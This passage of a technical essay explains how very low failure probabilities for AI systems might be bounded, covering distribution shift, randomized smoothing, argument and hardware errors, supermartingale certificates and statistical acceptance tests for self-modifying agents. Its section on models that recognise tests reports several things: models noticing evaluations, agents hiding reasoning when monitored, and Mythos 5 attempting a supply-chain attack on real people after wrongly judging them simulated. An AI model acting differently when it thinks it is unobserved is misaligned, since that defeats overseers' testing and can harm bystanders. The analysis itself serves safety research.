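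In this case, a feasible number of trials gives a guarantee for every deployment distribution, with a 10^-100 chance that it is false. The guarantee requires the correct rule to be exactly a halfspace, and someone who can answer all 200,000 questions correctly. The learner also has to abstain near the boundary. When most of the data lie near the boundary, Klivans and colleagues transform the inputs to move many of them away from it, then repeat the procedure on those that remain.

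*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends these guarantees to neural networks. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends them to systems that imitate an expert's sequence of actions and may stop partway through if conditions have changed. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) extends them to learners that receive inputs one at a time, some from an adversary, and must answer or abstain without a clean training set.

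Real data rarely follow a simple rule exactly, so researchers also study cases where even the best rule in the class makes mistakes. The error bound for the abstaining method in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) multiplies the classifier's training error by a factor R greater than 1, much as C multiplied the failure probability. The bound also includes the best rule's own error in deployment.

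A standard bound on the deployment error adds three terms: the training error, a measure of how much the inputs have changed, and λ, the lowest combined error that a single rule can achieve on both the training and deployment distributions. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that λ generally can't be estimated without labels from deployment, which the learner doesn't have. Suppose spammers start sending messages that look like ordinary invoices. The inputs may hardly change, but the correct labels do, and the learner can't detect that from any amount of unlabeled email.

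Stavropoulos found a way to remove the training error from the bound. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time and nothing changes in deployment, the earlier guarantee for testable learning allows an error of about 3%, and the new one about 2%. For halfspaces with d features, however, a broad class of algorithms needs an amount of work that grows at least like d raised to a multiple of 1/ε to get within ε of the new guarantee, so halving ε roughly squares the minimum work.

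None of the methods that learn only from samples comes near 10^-100. Even when deployment matches the tests, learning a rule to within error ε takes at least about 1/ε examples for all but trivial classes of rules.

### Adding noise to the input

*Randomized smoothing* protects a classifier against small changes to its input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and takes the classifier's most common answer.

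Suppose the classifier gives this answer to a noisy copy with probability at least P, where P is above one half. An attacker who moves the input by a distance r moves the center of the noise by r/σ standard deviations. This is the same kind of change as the shifted bell curve above. The worst possible classifier for the defender is one that changes its answer at a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's move. Even then, the probability of the original answer stays above one half as long as

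r < σ × z(P),

where z(P) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share P of the area to its left.

If the classifier gives the same answer on 100,000 noisy copies, the defender can conclude that P is at least 0.99993, with a 0.1% chance of error. This protects against changes of up to 3.8σ. If the chance of error must be 10^-100, the lower bound on P falls to 0.9977 and the protected distance falls to 2.8σ. Reducing the chance of error by 97 orders of magnitude therefore shortens the protected distance by only about a quarter.

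The 10^-100 figure is valid here because the defender generates the noise and so knows its distribution. The defender also makes the copies from the actual deployment input, so no test distribution is involved. But the guarantee covers only whether a small change to the input would alter the answer, not whether the answer is right.

Cohen and colleagues found that 49% of answers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were both right and protected against changes of up to 0.5, on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this share to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. Both figures are ordinary test results that could change with different photographs. The protected distance is also small. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical ImageNet input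 alters each by about a third of one brightness level.

### Optimizers and attackers

In all these examples, something outside the system determines which inputs it receives. An AI system that acts in the world partly determines its own inputs. If it searches for the best action, it may find situations that no test covered. This was part of Yudkowsky's worry about evolutionary algorithms, which keep unusual variants if they score well.

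Searching over a limited number of actions can raise the failure probability only by a limited factor. Suppose a system draws N random actions from a tested distribution and takes the one with the highest score. It can take an action only if that action is among the N draws, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as in testing. Choosing the best of 1,000 can therefore raise a failure probability of 10^-100 to at most 10^-97. In 2016, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent with a similar limit. It picks at random from, say, the top 1% of a trusted distribution of actions, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely.

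A system that takes the best of ten options a hundred times in a row can make a sequence of actions up to 10^100 times as likely as in testing, which is enough to use up the whole margin. A system that calculates the best action directly, instead of choosing from a fixed number of random samples, has no such limit and may choose an action that random sampling would never have produced.

An attacker who knows of an input with a probability of 10^-90 in ordinary use can also raise that probability to 1 by submitting it every time. The composite numbers that cryptographic libraries wrongly accepted as prime were extremely rare among numbers of their size, but once Albrecht and colleagues had built one, they could use it repeatedly.

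### Models that recognize tests

Advanced language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. This is worse than most mismatches between testing and deployment because whether the model fails may depend on whether it detects a test. Testing with too few Spanish prompts also gives the wrong distribution, but English prompts are probably not the reason the model behaves well.

Suppose a model never fails on inputs it identifies as tests, and fails on all others with probability x. If it identifies a share r of the tests and never mistakes real use for a test, it fails with probability (1 − r)x in testing and x in deployment. The failure rate in deployment is therefore 1/(1 − r) times the rate in testing. If r is 96%, the deployment rate is 25 times as high, and a tester who wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs 750,000 tests without a failure instead of 30,000. If the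 model identifies every test, passing them provides no information about x, however many there are.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

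The 96% can't simply replace r in the calculation, because it counts every run in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it concluded that it was or behaved differently as a result. The figure also comes from one model in one set of tests. If the model considers this possibility just as often during ordinary work, doing so doesn't distinguish tests from real use. The other 4% of runs may also be unusual, for example because they offered no temptation to misbehave. The finding does show that testers can't assume this model treats a test as ordinary work.

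Other evidence suggests that models behave differently when they think they are being watched. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after OpenAI told them a program was monitoring them.

Anthropic has published a figure closer to r. It examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioral tests for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It found such cases in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

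A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

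The calculation above assumed that the model never mistakes real use for a test. This incident shows that it can, and that doing so can be dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

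More realistic tests would help only up to a point. Suppose a model sees equal numbers of tests and real tasks, and the best possible method of telling them apart is right 51% of the time. The total variation distance between the two is then 0.02, so the model could fail on 2% of real tasks without failing a single test. To rule out a difference in failure probability of more than 10^-100 in this way, the tests would have to be so realistic that the best method's probability of being right exceeded 1/2 by no more than 5 × 10^-101.

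## Wrong assumptions and risks that add up over many steps

Every calculated failure probability depends on the argument behind it. If A means that the argument is sound and X means that the system fails, the total risk is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The calculation supplies only P(X given A). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this formula to examine estimates of catastrophic risks. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

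Suppose a calculation gives a failure probability of 10^-100, and the argument behind it has a 10^-6 chance of being wrong. Someone who doesn't know how likely the system is to fail if the argument is wrong can claim only that the failure probability is at most about 10^-6. Someone with good reason to think the system would still fail only once in a thousand uses can claim 10^-9. Both limits would be the same if the calculation gave 10^-400. Anyone claiming 10^-100 would have to show that the system fails with probability at most 10^-94 even if the argument is wrong, which would take a second argument almost as strong as the first.

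Formal proofs have the same limitation. A proof that failure is impossible makes P(X given A) zero but does not change the other term.

When a calculated probability is extremely low, doubts about the argument behind it nearly always raise the overall estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that, in general, such doubts might just as well lower an estimate as raise it.

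### How often arguments are wrong

A 10^-6 chance of error would be very good by scientific standards. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the share of flawed papers is probably higher. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Ord and colleagues thought 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable guess for the chance that a risk analyst makes an error in a simple calculation.

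One of their examples was a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some physicists had wondered whether it could create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. The analysis put this risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

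The argument turned out to be flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be around to observe a world in which they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below 10^-12 per year, which is lower than the original but depends on further assumptions, including a model of how planets form.

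Errors can occur in the theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, or in the calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7. An example of a calculation error is a bug in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. A computer-checked proof can eliminate most calculation errors, but it can't show that the model resembles the real system.

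Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the risk of error. Physicists gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider: they should evaporate, they should not be able to lose their electric charge, and if they could do damage, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that 34 arguments are all wrong is 10^-102. But each argument would have to support a figure of 10^-100 by itself. A common cause, such as a mistake in a theory they all use, could also make them all wrong together.

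### Errors in the computer

Measured error rates support the 2013 remark that even a deterministic theorem prover fails with a probability far above 10^-100.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 study at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Over six months, researchers wrote about 97 petabytes of data to 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, about 1.2 × 10^-9 of the total.

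Processors can also calculate wrongly without reporting an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines that found hundreds of faulty processors. A later figure for the company, now Meta, is about 1 faulty machine in 1,000. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that processors with known faults of this kind produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days.

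If 1 machine in 1,000 is faulty and produces errors at that rate, a machine picked at random has a chance of about 8 × 10^-7 of producing a wrong output in any given hour. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies. Most wrong outputs wouldn't make a theorem prover accept a false theorem, but even if only one in a billion did, the chance of accepting one would be about 10^-15 per hour, 85 orders of magnitude above 10^-100.

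Running the prover again on the same machine may not help, because faulty processors tend to repeat their errors. If it ran on 17 machines, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of error, the probability that all of them would err would be below 10^-100, but a bug in the prover could still affect all 17.

### What a conditional figure is good for

A calculated figure of 10^-100 can still be useful because it shows where the remaining risk lies. For example, someone who already runs 167 rounds of the Miller-Rabin test and wants to make it safer should check the random number generator (the weak point in GMP), the code and the processor instead of adding rounds.

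Ord and colleagues accepted that some small probabilities can be trusted. They repeated Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly estimate probabilities below one in a million. They also applied their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

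### One shared risk or a billion separate ones

The aim in 2013 was an AI that could modify itself a billion times in a row without each modification adding a significant new chance of disaster. For this aim, it matters a great deal whether the modifications share one risk or each add a separate one.

Suppose the AI proves every modification safe from the same axioms, which have a one in a million chance of being false. The total risk from false axioms is one in a million, whether there are ten modifications or a billion. But if each modification has its own independent one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of making a billion modifications without a disaster is about 10^-434. A shared cause of failure therefore makes the total risk over successive modifications lower than independent causes would, although it makes redundant safeguards less reliable.

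To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion modifications, each modification can carry a risk of at most about 10^-11. The figure in the 2013 exchange, 10^-100, is 89 orders of magnitude stricter and would keep the total below 1% for 10^98 modifications.

Testing could in principle get the risk from one modification below 10^-11. Suppose a modification fails with an unknown probability x on each use, and the AI adopts it only after n tests without a failure. The chance that it passes all the tests and then fails the first time the AI uses it is x(1 − x)^n. For any x, this is at most about 1/(2.7n), because a modification that fails often will probably fail a test, and one that fails rarely will probably work when used. Getting this below 10^-11 takes about 37 billion tests. At a million tests per second, testing one modification would take about ten hours, but testing a billion of them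 would take more than a million years. The calculation assumes that the tests match real use and that the AI uses each modification only once.

The risk doesn't have to be the same for every modification. One participant in 2013 pointed out that if the risks are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, their sum is less than 2%, however many there are. The 99th modification would then need a risk of 10^-100, but the risks can decline more slowly than that. If the kth modification has a risk of 0.006/k², the total stays below 1%, and the billionth modification can have a risk of 6 × 10^-21. A risk of 0.01/k declines too slowly, because the sum is about 0.21 after a billion modifications and grows without limit.

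Another participant asked why independent risks would fall at all. They might if people or simpler AIs solved many of the AI's problems for it in the meantime, but the participant found that implausible. The reply was that an AI's goals might become more stable over time, much as China's economy began to grow steadily after a long stagnation. This analogy gives a reason to hope that the risks will shrink, but it can't be used to calculate how fast.

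### The martingale proposal

A *martingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets. If the expected next value is never above the current value, the quantity is a *supermartingale*.

In 2013, a participant proposed using martingales to make failures correlated, so that a chance of moving away from failure balances every step toward it. This could limit the total risk over a very long time, even if every step is highly random. Others asked which quantity was supposed to be the martingale.

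Benja Fallenstein, another participant, suggested an interpretation in which a civilization controls a share X of the universe's resources and is lost for good if X ever reaches 0. Suppose it finds a strategy for which the expected future share is never below the present share. Since X can't exceed 1, its expected value at any later time is at most the probability that X is still above 0. The chance of survival is therefore at least as large as the present share. For example, a civilization that starts with 99% of the resources has at least a 99% chance of never losing them all. For an AI, X would be some measure of its quality that reaches 0 exactly when there is a catastrophe.

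By this argument, the total risk is at most the starting value of 1 − X. A bound of 10^-100 would therefore require the AI to start with a quality within 10^-100 of perfect.

Fallenstein thought the proposal mostly restated the problem, because everyone already wanted a positive probability that a failure never happens, and the martingale condition didn't provide a way to achieve it. The proposer replied that the restatement was useful because it suggested a design. An AI could keep a combined score for risk and ignorance, and act only if it didn't expect the action to raise the score. It could then take a small risk if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks.

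The proposal requires evidence that the expected value doesn't get worse at each step. Another participant argued that statistical testing can't provide this unless the problem is i.i.d., because otherwise every change of context breaks the guarantee. The proposer answered that not all statistical tests assume i.i.d. data.

### A walk that almost never reaches zero

A simple random walk shows how much the proposal could achieve. Suppose an AI's quality starts at 568. Each modification independently raises it by 1 with probability 0.6 or lowers it by 1 with probability 0.4, and a catastrophe occurs if it reaches 0. Although 40% of the modifications make the AI worse, the probability that its quality ever reaches 0, even over an unlimited number of modifications, is (0.4/0.6)^568, just below 10^-100.

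To see why, let X be the quality and let M = (2/3)^X. When X rises by 1, M is multiplied by 2/3, and when X falls by 1, M is multiplied by 3/2. The average multiplier is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so M is a martingale. It starts just below 10^-100 and equals 1 if there is a catastrophe.

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how likely this is. A supermartingale that starts at m and is never negative has at most an m/c chance of ever reaching a higher value c. For example, a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at $100 would expect to end up with more than $1, which is impossible with fair bets. In the same way, M has at most a 10^-100 chance of ever reaching 1. Unlike a sum of the risks of separate steps, this bound does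 not grow with the number of steps.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6.

| Actual chance that a modification raises quality | Chance of a catastrophe, starting from 568 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10^-100 |
| 0.59 | 2 × 10^-90 |
| 0.55 | 3 × 10^-50 |
| 0.51 | 10^-10 |
| 0.50 or less | 1 |

A tester can measure the chance that a modification raises the quality fairly well. If 600,000 of a million observed modifications raise it, the chance is at least 0.599 with 95% confidence, which gives a catastrophe probability of about 10^-99. As with the fitted bell curve, this works because the tester already knows the form of the process.

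But the tester may be wrong about the form. Suppose one modification in a billion takes the quality straight to 0. A tester who observed a million modifications would almost certainly not see one of these, yet the probability of a catastrophe over a billion modifications would be at least 63%. And if a change of context permanently lowers the chance of improvement to 0.5 or less, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

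The proposer was nevertheless right that the process needn't be i.i.d. Ville's inequality still gives 10^-100 if the chance of improvement varies from step to step and depends on everything that happened before, as long as it never falls below 0.6 and each change is still of size 1. But it is hard to know that these conditions will hold for future steps.

### Certificates for learned controllers

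Engineers can now find a suitable supermartingale automatically for some small physical systems. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a kind of certificate for neural networks that steer a system toward a target despite random disturbances. The certificate bounds the chance of ever entering an unsafe state on the way.

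The certificate is a function V that assigns a positive number to every state of the system. To show that the chance of entering an unsafe state is at most one in a million, V must be at most 1 wherever the system can start and at least a million in every unsafe state. In every state outside the target where V is below a million, its expected value must fall by at least some fixed amount at each step. By Ville's inequality, V then has at most a one in a million chance of ever reaching a million. If V stays below a million, the steady expected fall ensures that the system reaches the target.

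V is usually a neural network too. One program trains V, and another tries to prove that V meets the conditions. The second program divides the possible states into small cells. A limit on how steeply V can change lets the proof cover every state in each cell. If the second program finds a state that violates the conditions, the first program trains V again with that state as an example.

A function that rises from 1 to a million is steep, so the cells have to be very small. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by working with the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. The method proved success probabilities of 99.9999% on all four problems with two-dimensional states, in less than three minutes on average. With three dimensions, it reached 99.9999% on one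 problem and 99.99% on another. With four, it reached 99.99% in only five of ten runs, which took up to 90 minutes.

The theorem sets no lower limit on the failure probability. For a probability of 10^-100, the logarithm would have to reach about 230. But the method assumes that the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances are exactly right. If the model leaves out a gust of wind that occurs once in a trillion steps, the certificate doesn't cover it.

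*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the method to systems that change continuously instead of in steps, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes how to train a controller and its certificate together for such systems.

A certificate can still give a guarantee after the context changes. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) gave the example of a warehouse robot with at least an 88% chance of getting safely from one room to another, until an obstacle turns up in a nearby room. Their method assumes that anything could happen in that room and looks up the lowest value of V there. If it is 3.33, the robot has at most a 1/3.33 = 30% chance of ever entering the room, so it still has at least a 70% chance of success. This takes no new training, but someone has to know where the change occurred. The bound can also weaken by many orders of magnitude.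 If V is as low as 1,000 anywhere in the changed region, a bound of 10^-100 becomes 10^-3.

These certificates don't yet resolve Fallenstein's objection for an AI that rewrites itself, the case that started the discussion, because nobody has equations of motion for such an AI.

### Acceptance tests for self-modifying agents

Researchers have also used Ville's inequality to decide when an AI agent should adopt a change to itself. In most of this work, the agent changes its instructions, tools or code while the underlying language model stays the same.

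An agent that keeps any change that raises its score on a small set of test problems can adopt useless changes that scored higher by luck. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested this with small language models that edited their own instructions and checked each edit on the same 40 math problems. When no real improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 such changes per run. One model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

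ZayxShawn's alternative is a test based on betting. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets half of its money on the new version for each remaining problem. The money is multiplied by 1.5 if only the new version is right and by 0.5 if only the old one is. If the new version is no better, the money is a supermartingale, meaning that it isn't expected to grow, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The agent adopts the change if the money reaches $20, which takes at least eight wins. In experiments with one real improvement among many useless proposals, the test accepted only the real improvement in all five runs of each model.

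If the 5% were replaced with 10^-100, the money would have to reach $10^100. That would take at least 568 wins, the same number as in the random walk, because each win again corresponds to a factor of 3/2.

This guarantee applies to each proposed change separately. If the limit is 5% for each change, an agent that considers 1,000 useless changes could adopt 50 of them on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limited the chance of ever adopting a useless or harmful change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. Their method replaces the proof with a statistical test and divides a total error budget among the tests. For example, the first test could get half of the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and the kth 1/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up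 to at most the whole budget, and the tests don't have to be independent.

This is the 2013 remark about shrinking risks put into practice. The chance of a mistake falls because each test is stricter than the last, so nobody has to hope that it will fall by itself. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, an agent that relied on a quick check adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the stricter tests, this never happened, but they needed about nine times as many evaluations. (A separate 5% test for each change did equally well in that simulation.)

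Stricter tests also reject more real improvements. In another simulation, a modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance of passing at the stricter level set for the tenth attempt. Both tests had the same maximum number of observations.

These guarantees also require that the agent can't alter the test, the test data or the record of the budget. Sengupta pointed out in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) that an agent that modifies itself may influence the data it learns from and the way its work is judged. The usual theorems assume these are fixed independently of the agent. When they aren't, the conclusions may still be true, but the theorems no longer guarantee them. This resembles the 2013 objection about changes of context. Sengupta's system includes a test for changes to the agent's code, but Sengupta left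 it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long.

The effect of a changing context is easier to handle if it has a known limit. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added up the guaranteed improvements from a series of changes and subtracted the total shift in the distribution of tasks. This works even if the steps depend on one another. But if the distribution shifts by 0.001 per step, the total shift after 1,000 steps is 1, which is as large as the whole range of possible scores.

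An agent can also lose its guarantees by becoming too flexible. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, gave the example of a program that fits more and more complicated curves because each one improves its score. If nothing limits the complexity, the program can eventually fit any data, and a good fit no longer shows that it will do well on new data. They proved that, for i.i.d. data, a self-modifying agent can preserve learning guarantees that hold for every distribution only if the complexity of everything it could turn itself into has a fixed limit.

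All these acceptance tests compare average scores, so they don't address Yudkowsky's worry about rare catastrophes. Wu, Yin and colleagues tested a new version of an image classifier on 25,000 randomly drawn pictures. The new version alone was right on 3,941 of them, and the old version alone on 954. If the new version were no better, the chance of a result this one-sided would be at most about 2 × 10^-427. So the objector in 2013 was right that a statistical test can easily reach 10^-400, but Wu, Yin and colleagues state that their method places no bound on catastrophic losses.
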